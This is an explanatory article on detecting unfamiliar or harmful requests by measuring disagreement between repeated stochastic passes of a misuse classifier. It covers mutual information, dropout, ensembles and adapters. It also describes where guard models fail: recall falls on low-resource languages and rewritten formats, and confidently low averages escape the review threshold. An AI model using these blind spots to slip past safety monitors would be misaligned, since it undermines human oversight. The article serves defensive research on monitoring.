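# Disagreement between repeated classifier passes as a sign of unfamiliar requests in misuse detection, and how it holds up against evasion

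## What is a disagreement detector, and which failures is it meant to catch?

A misuse classifier, which many papers call a guard model, estimates the probability that a request to an AI system, or the system's reply, is harmful. A disagreement detector is an addition that runs the classifier several times on the same input, with some randomness switched on so that the outputs can differ, and measures how much they vary. Each run is called a stochastic pass. Widely scattered outputs suggest that the input is unlike the classifier's training examples, which is a reason for a person or a stronger model to review it before anyone relies on the classification.

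An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the training examples, whether it is harmful or harmless. Such inputs are unavoidable because developers train a classifier on the messages they could collect or invent, and the public also sends it messages of other kinds.

### The classifier and its threshold

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a set of classifiers that run alongside the main conversation, each designed to detect one kind of harm. When one raises a flag, the company can add instructions that steer the reply, stop the reply, or act against the account. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage check for biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks. A fast classifier picks out conversations on those topics, then a slower model trained to reason about safety assigns the reply to a threat category, if any fits, and blocks high-risk replies.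 Accounts that cross a risk threshold may get deeper automated review and, in some cases, human review. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper on an openly available guard model, lists logging a request, routing it elsewhere and escalating it as possible responses besides blocking.

These arrangements usually rely on a single number. As Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safety Reconstructed*, a guard model outputs a probability that the text is unsafe, whether it judges the request alone or the reply in light of the request, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the text counts as harmful. Lek and colleagues use 0.5, the standard choice for comparing models. An operator can also choose the threshold based on the false alarm rate it will tolerate, for example so that only 1% of known harmless conversations exceed it.

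That 1% is a false-positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that the system flags, or ten in every 1,000 harmless messages. The true-positive rate, also called recall, is the share it flags of the inputs it is meant to catch, such as 78 out of 100 requests for help with fraud. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it, so a figure for one means little without the other. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports both rates for a system in which Claude rates the safety of its own conversations. At a 1% false-positive rate, the system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful. The 78% doesn't account for harmful conversations that both missed.

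A small bank might offer its customers an AI assistant and train a classifier on English messages, some asking for help with fraud and the rest asking ordinary questions about cards, loans and transfers. A customer then writes in Swahili, which does not appear in the training data, to ask how to tell whether a text message really came from the bank. The classifier returns a probability of harm of 0.08, well under the threshold, and the assistant answers.

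### Why a low probability can mean very little

The verdict of 0.08 happens to be right. A second customer might ask in Swahili for help writing the fake text message, and the classifier might well return 0.08 for that request too.

This happens because training rewards any feature that separates the harmful examples from the harmless ones in the training set, including a superficial one. Lek and colleagues show this with a harmless request that contains the words "credit card details". They fed the request to several guard models a piece at a time and tracked the predicted probability of harm. In the conventional guards, the credit-card phrase largely determined the verdict, and moving it elsewhere in the text could flip that verdict. WildGuard, one of the stronger models in their comparison, correctly passed only 77% of a set of harmless but alarmingly worded prompts like "how to kill a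 mosquito".

Those are false alarms on English text. The same reliance on familiar cues produces misses when those cues are absent. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained only on cats and dogs, which must label a picture of an airplane as one or the other. If the airplane shares a feature that separates dogs from cats in the training pictures, the classifier may call it a dog with high confidence. Ordinary training does not push the probability towards the middle when an input is strange. Lek and colleagues count a wrong prediction as overconfident when the model's confidence exceeds 90%. The bank's classifier would exceed that threshold on the second Swahili message, since a 0.08 probability of harm is 92% confidence that the message is harmless.

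Measurements on real guard models fit this account, though each has limits. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), a study of misinformation across languages, tested guard models on requests to write up false claims. Llama Guard 3, a widely used classifier from Meta, flagged fewer than 10% of the requests in Igbo, but often more than 30–50% in other languages. The classifier catches these subtle harms poorly in every language, so the gap between languages is stronger evidence than the low rate in Igbo alone. *SingGuard* (2026) compared models more widely and found that several flag too little outside English, so the flags they raise are accurate but their recall collapses. Unfamiliar formats can lower detection as much as unfamiliar languages. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested an 8-billion-parameter LlamaGuard model on 100 unsafe prompts in plain English, then on the same prompts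 rewritten in three forms that the model had not seen in training. The model caught 72% of the original prompts, but 50%, 20% and 12% of the rewritten ones. The sample is small and the classifier is no longer new, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop from 72% to 12%.

An unfamiliar language does not always make a system less safe. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) sent harmful prompts in ten languages to 61 configurations of commercial chat models, ten times each. The models behaved less consistently from one run to the next in less widely resourced languages, yet 22 of the 61 configurations failed most often in English. Although the study tested chat models' own refusals rather than a separate classifier, it suggests that less consistent behaviour does not always mean more frequent safety failures.

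### A second question about the same input

If a classifier's probability is a poor guide on unfamiliar inputs, one remedy is to test separately whether an input is unfamiliar. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes guard models, which judge whether a conversation is safe, from out-of-distribution detectors, which judge whether it resembles what has been seen before. A conversation that fails either test deserves attention. The paper's benchmark confirmed that guard models often miss kinds of failure absent from their training. It includes several out-of-distribution detectors, only one of which is based on disagreement between models.

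Crossing the two questions gives four cases, here with the bank's messages.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | An English question about a loan | An English request for help with a fake invoice |
| Unfamiliar | A Swahili question about spotting fake texts | A Swahili request for help writing fake texts |

The detector is meant to catch the case in the bottom right-hand corner, a harmful request in a form the classifier has not learned. It helps much less with the English request about the fake invoice. The classifier may get that request wrong because the wording is mild or because somebody mislabelled similar examples in training, but the request is still of a familiar kind, so even a perfect detector of unfamiliarity would not flag it. Disagreement therefore cannot be expected to catch all of a classifier's errors.

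A disagreement detector can flag harmless requests because they are unfamiliar, as with the Swahili question about spotting fake texts. Most people who write to a bank in Swahili have ordinary banking requests, as do most people who paste in an odd file format or use a dialect the developers overlooked. When harmful requests are rare in the traffic as a whole, the unfamiliar requests will normally be mostly harmless too. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and their benchmark includes a test set of harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili. They say developers can add harmless unfamiliar requests to the training data once someone has checked them, so that the classifier learns to recognize them. This works for a language, but less well for a stream of one-off requests that are each unusual in a different way.

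For the same reason, a high disagreement score is a poor ground for refusing a request. Blocking on it would amount to refusing service to people for writing in Swahili. Sending the message to review takes time and sacrifices some privacy, but it allows a reviewer to find out which of the two Swahili messages it is. The classifier can also err in the other direction, giving a harmless but unfamiliar message a high probability of harm, and review can clear that message.

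### Two ways of being unsure

A classifier's uncertainty has two sources, and only one of them has to do with unfamiliarity.

Suppose an English-speaking customer asks the bank's assistant for a sample letter in which a bank asks people to confirm their account details. The customer may run fraud-awareness courses or may be about to commit fraud. The classifier has seen thousands of messages like this one, some labelled harmful and some harmless, and another thousand would not help, because the text alone does not show which kind it is. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from real ambiguity in the input or its label. The Swahili message may be clear to anyone who reads Swahili, and a few thousand labelled Swahili examples would probably enable the classifier to judge it too. The classifier's uncertainty about that message is epistemic, which means it comes from a lack of training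 data or knowledge. *Bayesian Topological Convolutional Neural Nets* (2025) states the usual test, which is that more data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

A probability near 0.5 does not show which of the two sources of uncertainty is present, but repeated passes may. On the ambiguous English letter, five passes might return 0.48, 0.52, 0.50, 0.47 and 0.53, agreeing that the probability is close to 0.5. On the Swahili message they might return 0.02, 0.04, 0.60, 0.03 and 0.11, which average 0.16 but vary widely. The usual score for this disagreement is mutual information, which is the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual passes. It is close to 0 for the letter and about 0.22, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the Swahili message. Predictive entropy, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction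 alone, mixes the two sources and would be higher for the English letter. *Logit Disagreement* (2025) gives this mixing as a reason predictive entropy can do badly at finding unfamiliar inputs when the ordinary traffic is itself noisy.

In practice, the two kinds of uncertainty are harder to separate. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, a 2026 paper on reading facial expressions, tests a system that defers on faces with high aleatoric uncertainty and rejects inputs with high epistemic uncertainty. Faces that human annotators disagreed on tended to have high aleatoric uncertainty, and out-of-distribution inputs tended to have high epistemic uncertainty. The study also measured how well each score identified the disputed faces, using AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen disputed face scores higher than a randomly chosen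 undisputed one. Random guessing would give 0.5. The aleatoric score reached 0.897, but the epistemic score, which ideally would be unaffected by ambiguity, still reached 0.861. A reviewer checking inputs with high epistemic scores should therefore expect a fair number to be familiar and merely ambiguous.

A disagreement detector is usually tested on how well it separates unfamiliar inputs from harmless, familiar traffic. If the unfamiliar inputs are requests in Swahili, an AUROC of 0.9 means that the detector is good at telling them apart from familiar traffic, but it doesn't measure whether the detector can identify which of them are attempts at fraud.

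### One message from arrival to decision

When the first Swahili message arrives, the bank runs the classifier once in the normal way and gets a score of 0.08, which alone would let the message through. The bank then runs the five stochastic passes and computes a disagreement score of 0.22.

To know whether 0.22 is high, the bank needs a second threshold. It scores a batch of ordinary English messages that it knows to be harmless and finds (in this invented case) that only 1% score above 0.10, so it uses 0.10 as the cut-off. The bank blocks a message when the classifier's probability exceeds 0.5 and the passes agree, sends it to review when the disagreement score exceeds 0.10, whatever the probability, and allows everything else. The Swahili message scored 0.22, so it goes to review. A colleague who reads Swahili sees a sensible question about fake texts, releases it and saves it for the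 next round of training. If the message had come from the would-be fraudster, review would have led to a refusal, whereas the classifier alone would have allowed it.

The detector works only if the passes disagree, and they may not. The five passes share the same English training data and, in the version that uses the least compute, nearly all of the same network. If they all rely on English fraud vocabulary, they may all score the fraudster's message at around 0.03. The disagreement score would then be near zero, and the assistant would help write the fake texts. Li and colleagues regard this as a flaw in the whole approach. They argue that the passes can only be uncertain about which known label fits, which is different from being uncertain whether the message is a familiar kind of input at all. On this view, disagreement is a proxy for unfamiliarity, and only measurement can show how good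 a proxy it is.

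## How does mutual information measure disagreement?

The Swahili message's score of 0.22 comes from a short calculation on five probabilities. The calculation twice uses entropy, a concept from information theory.

### Entropy

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is, given its probability. For a yes/no classifier that returns a probability p of harm, the formula is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

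Base-2 logarithms give entropy in bits. A probability of 0.5 has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for a yes/no question, and a probability of 0 or 1 has none. Entropy rises steeply as the probability moves away from 0 or 1. A probability of 0.02 has an entropy of 0.14 bits, 0.05 has 0.29 and 0.2 has 0.72. Entropy is symmetric around 0.5, so 0.95 has the same entropy as 0.05. Many papers instead use natural logarithms, which give entropy in nats, each equal to about 1.44 bits.

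The mutual information score depends on the dome shape of the entropy curve. Because of that shape, if you average any two probabilities, the entropy of the result is at least as high as the average of their two entropies.

### From several passes to one score

Suppose the classifier makes T stochastic passes on a message and returns the probabilities p₁ to p_T. The score then takes three steps.

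1. Average the probabilities to get p̄.
2. Take the entropy of that average, H(p̄). This is the predictive entropy.
3. Take the entropy of each pass separately, average those entropies, and subtract the result from the predictive entropy.

In one line:

mutual information = H(p̄) − [H(p₁) + … + H(p_T)] / T

The five passes gave the Swahili message scores of 0.02, 0.04, 0.60, 0.03 and 0.11. Their average is 0.16, which has an entropy of 0.63 bits. The individual scores have entropies of 0.14, 0.24, 0.97, 0.19 and 0.50 bits, which average 0.41. The mutual information is the difference, 0.22 bits.

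Mutual information is the entropy of the averaged probabilities minus the average entropy of the individual passes. The first term includes both the uncertainty within each pass and the disagreement between passes. The second includes only the uncertainty within each pass, so the difference measures the disagreement.

Three invented messages, with four passes each, show the difference.

| Passes | Average | Predictive entropy | Average entropy of single passes | Mutual information |
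|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.05, 0.95, 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |

The undecided passes at 0.5 and the split passes at 0.95 and 0.05 have the same average, so they have the same predictive entropy, but their mutual information differs. The undecided passes resemble the bank's ambiguous English letter. In the split case, each pass is confident, but half of them must be wrong. The unanimous passes at 0.02 have zero mutual information whether or not the message is harmless.

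Because the entropy curve is a dome, the score is never negative, and it is zero only when all the passes return the same probability. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024) gives an equivalent way to compute it, alongside several rival measures. The score equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each pass and the average of all the passes. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another, so the score can be read as the typical distance of a pass from the group.

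### What a label would teach

The score comes from active learning, in which the learning algorithm chooses which examples are worth paying someone to label. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) defines the best example as the one whose label is expected to remove the most uncertainty about the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The paper builds on work by Dennis Lindley in 1956 and David MacKay in 1992.

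Computing that directly is hard because a model can have a huge number of parameters, and the calculation would have to update beliefs about all of them for every candidate example and every label it might receive. Houlsby and colleagues avoided this by using the symmetry of mutual information, which means that a label would reveal as much about the parameters as the parameters would reveal about the label. What the parameters would reveal about the label is the uncertainty about the label when the parameters are unknown, minus the average uncertainty once they are known, which is the subtraction above. It involves only the entropies of labels, which are easy to compute for a yes/no question. They named the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, and many papers still call the score BALD.

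We can check the equality by hand using the split passes. If we treat the four passes as four versions of the classifier, each equally likely to be the right one, identifying the right one takes 2 bits of information. Suppose a reviewer then labels the message harmful. The two versions that returned 0.95 predicted this well and the two that returned 0.05 predicted it badly, so Bayes' rule raises the weight of each of the first two from 0.25 to 0.475 and cuts the weight of each of the other two to 0.025. The remaining uncertainty about which version is right is 1.29 bits. The label therefore provides 0.71 bits, which matches the score in the table, and a label of harmless would provide the same amount.

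In the undecided passes, all four versions gave the label the same probability, so learning the label would provide no evidence for one version over another. Predictive entropy is therefore a poor guide to what needs labelling. Houlsby and colleagues note that methods based on it can keep selecting examples near the boundary between classes or in noisy regions. For the bank, that would mean a review queue full of ambiguous sample letters.

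Houlsby and colleagues worked with Gaussian processes, which are statistical models with an explicit distribution over the functions that fit the data. Ordinary neural networks lack one. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani made the link to neural networks through dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units. They argued in 2016 that leaving dropout on after training, and running the network repeatedly, is roughly like sampling from the versions of the network that the training data leave plausible. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) uses the three steps above, with dropout producing the passes. In the now-standard reading of the formula, predictive entropy is total uncertainty, the average entropy of the passes is the aleatoric part, and mutual information is the epistemic part. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic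 Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith and colleagues, 2024) traces this reading to Gal's 2016 thesis and a 2017 paper by Gal and others.

*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that mutual information with the parameters makes sense only if the parameters are random, which they are in Bayesian statistics but not in a network trained once. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) notes that people often use the score with dropout even though the network does not update in a Bayesian way when new labels arrive. The 0.71 bits in the example measure only the information a label would give about which of those four versions is right. If all four share a mistake, a label could be far more useful than the score suggests.

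### The ceiling on the score

Mutual information equals the predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the single passes. Entropy is never negative, so mutual information can't exceed the predictive entropy, and the two are equal only when every pass returns exactly 0 or 1. If every pass confidently makes the same mistake, the predictive entropy is low, so mutual information is low too and the mistake can escape detection.

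A confident error therefore scores near zero, even if the passes are not unanimous. Whenever their average is close to 0 or 1, the predictive entropy is small, and the score cannot exceed it. A message whose passes average less than about 0.013 cannot reach the bank's review threshold of 0.10. Smith and Gal point out the same bound. It also makes a confident average an obvious target for anyone trying to evade detection.

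With only a few passes, the maximum is even lower. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, worked out which combinations of scores a finite number of passes can produce. For example, five passes that average 0.02 add up to 0.10, so they disagree most when one is at 0.10 and the other four are at 0. The mutual information is then just under 0.05, about a third of the 0.14 that the simple bound would allow. Christensen and colleagues proved the general rule for two labels, the case that matters here. For more labels it is a conjecture, though their simulations support it.

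The rule makes the bank's blind spot considerably larger. With five passes, any message whose average probability is below about 0.04 stays under the review threshold, however much the passes disagree. To catch disagreement among very low probabilities, the bank has to run more passes or lower its threshold, and a lower threshold sends more harmless messages to review.

Christensen and colleagues think the ceiling also helps explain why larger networks show less disagreement. In their experiments with image classifiers, mutual information fell to roughly 20% of predictive entropy in the largest networks. But the same networks were better at detecting unfamiliar images. Detection depends on unfamiliar inputs scoring higher than familiar ones, which can still happen when all the scores shrink.

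### Variance as an approximation

Some early work on dropout used the variance of the passes, their average squared distance from the mean, instead of entropy. Smith and Gal showed why this works fairly well. Entropy is minus the sum of p log p over the labels. Replacing log p with the first term of its series expansion, p − 1, turns entropy into the sum of p(1 − p). When this is substituted into the formula for mutual information, most terms cancel, leaving the variance of the passes for each label, summed over the labels.

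The replacement is accurate only when p is close to 1, so the approximation is rough. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, derived a better one by expanding the entropy itself around the average prediction. For each label they divide the variance by the average probability of that label, then add the results and halve them. For a yes/no classifier with variance v, that comes to

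mutual information ≈ v / [2 p̄ (1 − p̄)] nats

The two approximations coincide when the average is 0.5, so both give 0.58 bits for the split passes, against a true value of 0.71. For the Swahili message, Smith and Gal's version gives 0.14 bits and Toure and Stephens's gives 0.27, while the true value is 0.22. Toure and Stephens offer a check for cases like this, based on how lopsided the passes are, and treat values above 0.3 as a warning. The Swahili passes, four low and one high, score well above that.

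The division by p̄ (1 − p̄) matters more than the exact numbers. Suppose two passes give one message scores of 0.45 and 0.55, and another message scores of 0.01 and 0.11. The variance is the same for both messages, but the mutual information is about 0.007 bits for the first and 0.037 for the second, five times as much. Going from 1% to 11% is a much larger change in what the classifier predicts than going from 45% to 55%. Variance has to shrink as the average approaches 0 or 1, a problem Toure and Stephens call boundary suppression.

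Most traffic to a misuse classifier is harmless and presumably scores near zero, so a detector that ranks messages by raw variance will tend to put those messages at the bottom of the list even when the passes disagree about them. Computing the entropies takes almost no extra compute once the passes have run, so there is little reason to use variance in a new system. Treating variance as an approximation of mutual information is mainly useful for interpreting older results from detectors that used variance.

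### The error from using few passes

The formula gives an exact score for the passes that ran, but the bank wants the score it would get from an unlimited number of passes. Christensen and colleagues note that an estimate from a limited number of passes is too low on average, and that the shortfall shrinks as passes are added.

Suppose that each pass on a message is equally likely to return 0.95 or 0.05, which gives a long-run score of 0.71. With two passes, both return the same number half the time, and the score is then zero. On average, two passes give a score of 0.36, four give 0.55 and ten give 0.65. Four passes will all agree one time in eight, and the bank would then see no disagreement even though the message's long-run score is 0.71.

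A statistical correction called the jackknife can remove most of the average shortfall. It leaves out each pass in turn, recomputes the score, and uses the drop to estimate how much higher the score would be with unlimited passes. In the invented case, it raises the four-pass average from 0.55 to 0.74, close to the truth. But the corrected score is still zero one time in eight, and it overshoots to 0.91 when the four passes split evenly.

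The average shortfall may not matter much for a review queue. If the bank sets its threshold using harmless messages scored with five passes and then scores live traffic with five passes, both sets of scores are too low, so the threshold already allows for some of the shortfall. If it sets the threshold using twenty passes but scores live traffic with five, it will miss more than it expects. The random variation is harder to deal with because the same message can score above the threshold on one attempt and below it on the next, and only more passes reduce this variation.

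### Does the score measure ignorance?

Some researchers doubt that mutual information measures epistemic uncertainty. The best-known criticism is in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, by Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022). They accept the mathematics but argue that mutual information measures conflict, while epistemic uncertainty is supposed to mean ignorance.

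Their main example compares two states of belief about the probability of harm. In the first, every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, which is the usual way to represent knowing nothing. In the second, the probability is either exactly 0 or exactly 1, with even odds. The second state reflects some knowledge, since it rules out every value in between, yet its mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum, while that of the first is only 0.28 bits.

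Whether this is a flaw depends on what the score is used for. If we know that the probability is either 0 or 1, but not which, a single label tells us, so it is worth a full bit, whereas one label barely narrows down a probability that could be anything from 0 to 1. Mutual information correctly measures the value of the next label, which is what Houlsby and colleagues asked about. It is a strange measure of how little the model knows, which is what people usually mean when they call the score epistemic uncertainty.

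Wimmer and colleagues raise several other objections. They point out that the score changes when a belief moves along the scale without changing width, but the effect in their example is tiny. A belief spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 scores about 0.039, and one spread from 0.45 to 0.85 scores about 0.043. (They print 0.08 for the latter, which appears to be a mistake.) Toure and Stephens also defend this sensitivity to location because it keeps the score from vanishing near 0 and 1. Variance lacks it and suffers from boundary suppression as a result. Wimmer and colleagues also claim that spreading a belief out while keeping its average fixed can fail to raise the score, which looks wrong. Fixing the average also fixes the predictive entropy, and because the entropy curve is dome-shaped, spreading the passes out can only lower their average entropy. The score therefore has to rise or stay the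 same.

The criticism of the aleatoric part is stronger. A classifier with little relevant training data can only estimate how ambiguous a message is by averaging over its own uncertain predictions, so the estimate also reflects its lack of data. Wimmer and colleagues trained image classifiers on growing shares of the available data, from 1% upwards. The ambiguity of the data did not change, but in three of four cases the estimated aleatoric uncertainty started high and fell as the training set grew. A detector that subtracts estimated ambiguity is therefore probably also subtracting some uncertainty caused by lack of data, which is a reason to monitor predictive entropy as well.

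One reply is that no measure is right in general, because each follows from a choice about how to penalise bad predictions. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) shows that logarithmic loss, which punishes confident mistakes severely, leads to mutual information, while squared error leads to variance. In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) argue on these grounds that there's no need to settle the matter with axioms, because the measure follows from choosing a loss that suits the task. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) points out a limitation of the loss that counts only whether the final label is right: the corresponding measure is zero whenever all the passes favour the same label. For example, two passes at 0.02 and 0.45 both favour the harmless label, so that measure would register no disagreement, although their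 mutual information is 0.22, the same as for the Swahili message.

Logarithmic loss seems a reasonable choice for misuse detection, where a confident "harmless" on a fraud request is the serious error. But Alamri and colleagues show that even with the loss fixed, whether disagreement counts as epistemic depends on what the operator deploys. If the bank acts on one randomly chosen pass, the disagreement reflects uncertainty about which pass it will get. If it acts on the average of all five, there is only one predictor, and the same quantity is part of that predictor's ordinary entropy. The reviewer sees the same number in both cases, so for triage the distinction mostly affects what the number is called.

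Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that mutual information is only an estimate of how much uncertainty more data would eventually remove, though people often treat it as the amount itself. The estimate can be very bad because the model has to simulate the future data from its own imperfect predictions. In their tests on models simple enough to work out exactly, the score was a better guide to how much the next observation would reveal about the parameters than to the long-run fall in uncertainty. This fits the score's record in active learning, where the next label matters most. It also suggests that a bank should not read 0.22 as a forecast of how much retraining would help.

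The criticism most relevant to unfamiliar requests comes from Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. Young imagines training data that all come from one region and contain no clue about the labels in another. A question about the second region then has a full bit of mutual information, so by the usual measure all of its uncertainty is epistemic. Epistemic uncertainty is supposed to be the kind that more data removes, but no amount of data from the first region will remove this uncertainty, while a single example from the second removes it completely. The bank's problem is similar, since another million English messages might teach its classifier nothing about Swahili. The usual definition of epistemic uncertainty should therefore specify that more data reduces it only if the data come from the right place.

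That part of Young's argument concerns the true mutual information, which an ideal Bayesian reasoner would compute. The other, more worrying part concerns the disagreement that real networks produce. Young set up a problem in which the correct probability was either 0.1 or 0.9, with even odds and nothing in the available data to show which. A set of networks that faithfully represented this uncertainty would have split between the two values, for a score of 0.53 bits. Young trained eight small networks on the problem and repeated the experiment ten times. The average score fell from 0.33 bits early in training to about 0.0005 by the end, because all eight networks learned to predict close to 0.5, the safest answer. Good training had removed the disagreement that was supposed to show the networks' uncertainty about the correct probability.

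The experiment is artificial, and it describes networks trained until they all reach the same best prediction. A classifier trained on one fixed dataset usually has many equally good solutions and may settle on any of them. Young also analysed a simple linear version of this case. There the models did disagree about unfamiliar inputs, but the amount depended on how widely the developer had spread their random starting values. Doubling that spread quadrupled the variance of the predictions, even though the data stayed the same. How informative a mutual information score is therefore depends on the process that makes the passes differ.

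## Where do the differing answers come from?

A trained classifier normally returns the same probability every time it processes the same message. To get five different probabilities, the bank has to change either the network or the message between passes.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout, the training technique that switches off randomly chosen units, changes the network with the least computation. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on after training.

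1. Train the classifier with dropout, so that each unit has, say, a 10% chance of being off at any moment.
2. Run the message through the network with dropout still on, and record the probability of harm.
3. Repeat with a new random choice of units until there are T probabilities.
4. Average them for the prediction, and compute their mutual information for the disagreement score.

*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) proved that a network with dropout before every layer of weights is equivalent to an approximation of a deep (multi-layer) Gaussian process. The method is practical because any classifier already trained with dropout can produce the disagreement score without retraining.

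An invented example shows how switching off units can reveal an unreliable verdict. Suppose the last layer adds up contributions from its units and converts the total into a probability, with a total of −2.4 giving 0.08. An English question about a loan and the Swahili message both have this total, but the English total comes from 24 units contributing −0.1 each, and the Swahili total from one unit contributing +2 and another −4.4. Dropout switches off some units and scales up the rest so that the total is unchanged on average. At a dropout rate of 0.1, a pass on the English question loses two or three units on average, and the probability usually stays between 0.06 and 0.10. Most passes on the Swahili message lose neither unit, but about one in eleven loses only the −4.4 unit, and the probability jumps to 0.90.

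The measured disagreement depends heavily on the number of passes. The −4.4 unit stays on in all five passes 59% of the time, and the bank's passes then hardly disagree. Ten passes reduce that chance to 35%, and twenty to 12%. Gal and Ghahramani found that ten passes gave a reasonable estimate, though they used 1,000 to draw smooth graphs. Their task was simple curve fitting, where the spread did not depend on one rare event.

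A higher dropout rate would catch the Swahili message more often, but it would also make the passes disagree more on familiar messages. At a rate of 0.5, scores for the loan question would typically range from 0.05 to 0.13. Gal and Ghahramani used rates from 0.005, in networks with only 50 units, up to 0.5 in an image classifier. When they compared 0.1 with 0.2 on the curve-fitting task, the higher rate gave more uncertainty early in training, but the difference had almost vanished by the end, presumably because the weights had adapted to the rate. This is a reason to test with the rate used in training. If a developer switches on dropout in a classifier that never trained with it, the theory no longer applies, and the disagreement may only show how poorly the network works with units missing.

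Developers also have to choose which layers to randomise. The theory assumes all of them, but Gal and Ghahramani's own image test used dropout only before the last layer. The passes still gave widely scattered outputs for a picture of the digit 1 rotated until the network classified it as a 5. *Augmenting Monte Carlo Dropout Classification Models with Unsupervised Learning Tasks* (Jin, Tan and colleagues, 2019), on detecting faults in machinery, used dropout only in the layers that encode the input. Other design choices also affect the uncertainty. In Gal and Ghahramani's curve-fitting task, it kept growing far from the training data with one common type of unit and levelled off with another.

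### Deep ensembles

All the dropout passes come from a single training run, but a deep ensemble uses several complete networks, each trained separately from its own random starting weights. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed this as a simple alternative to Bayesian methods. Every member classifies every message, and the same mutual information formula applies to the members' probabilities.

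The members of a deep ensemble all learn the same task from the same examples, so they disagree where the examples didn't determine the answer and it was left to chance. Most of this randomness seems to come from the starting weights. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) reports that when members already had different starting weights, also shuffling the training data differently for each one increased disagreement by only about 4%. Some developers also give each member a different random sample of the data, a technique called bootstrapping.

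The drawback is that five ensemble members take five times as much training, memory and computing at test time as one. That may be acceptable for a small classifier, but many misuse classifiers are language models with billions of parameters.

### Adapters on one shared model

Developers usually make such a classifier by fine-tuning a general language model, which means training it further on labelled examples after its pretraining on a huge body of text. An adapter reduces the number of values to train by leaving the original weights frozen and learning a small correction to them. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the correction to each large weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices. A matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns has 25 million entries, while a rank-8 adapter for it has 80,000.

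Small adapters make ensembles of large models practical. In *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023) trained ensembles of five adapters on a model with 13 billion parameters. The model took up 25 GB and each adapter about 30 MB, so the five adapters added less than 1% to its size. Each adapter started from different random numbers. On multiple-choice questions, the ensembles were generally more accurate than single adapters, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. They also beat Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles that retrained only the last layer.

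A Bayesian adapter replaces the separate adapters with a single adapter whose entries follow a probability distribution, and each pass draws a fresh version from that distribution. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compares the main ways of obtaining the distribution. BLoB learns an average and a variance for every entry in one of the adapter's two thin matrices. ScalaBL limits the randomness to a short list of numbers whose length equals the adapter's rank. The Laplace method fits a bell curve around a finished adapter, based on how sharply the error rises as the entries change. TFB adds random noise to a finished adapter, searching for the largest amount that keeps performance on a check set within a chosen tolerance. The developer's choice of tolerance therefore partly sets TFB's level of disagreement in advance.

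Disagreement between adapters has a narrower meaning than disagreement between separately trained networks. It shows that the labelled examples are consistent with more than one way of correcting this language model. Because every pass uses the same language model, the disagreement does not include uncertainty about the model itself.

The same score works for guard models that write out their verdicts. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) computes mutual information at every token (a word or part of a word) from several adapters on one frozen model. A guard model could apply that calculation when it writes "safe" or "unsafe".

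### Rewording the message

The bank can instead keep the network fixed and change the message. Another model can paraphrase it five times, or the bank can delete a few words at a time. The same formula applies, but it now measures how much the verdict depends on the wording, a property sometimes called perturbation consistency.

Disagreement between paraphrases overlaps only partly with unfamiliarity. Lek and colleagues' guard models could reverse their verdicts when a phrase about credit cards moved to another part of an English text, so rewording would produce disagreement even in a familiar language. Five Swahili paraphrases might all score 0.08 because none contains anything the classifier has learned to link to fraud. Paraphrasing can also change the meaning. If one version drops the detail that makes a request harmful, the classifier should score it differently.

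### Sampling verdicts from one fixed model

If the bank runs the same language model ten times on a request and counts how many of its written verdicts are "unsafe", the count only estimates a probability that the model could have given in a single pass. The network is the same in every run, and the verdicts differ only because the model picks its words at random when the temperature is above zero. Temperature is the setting that controls how often it picks less likely words.

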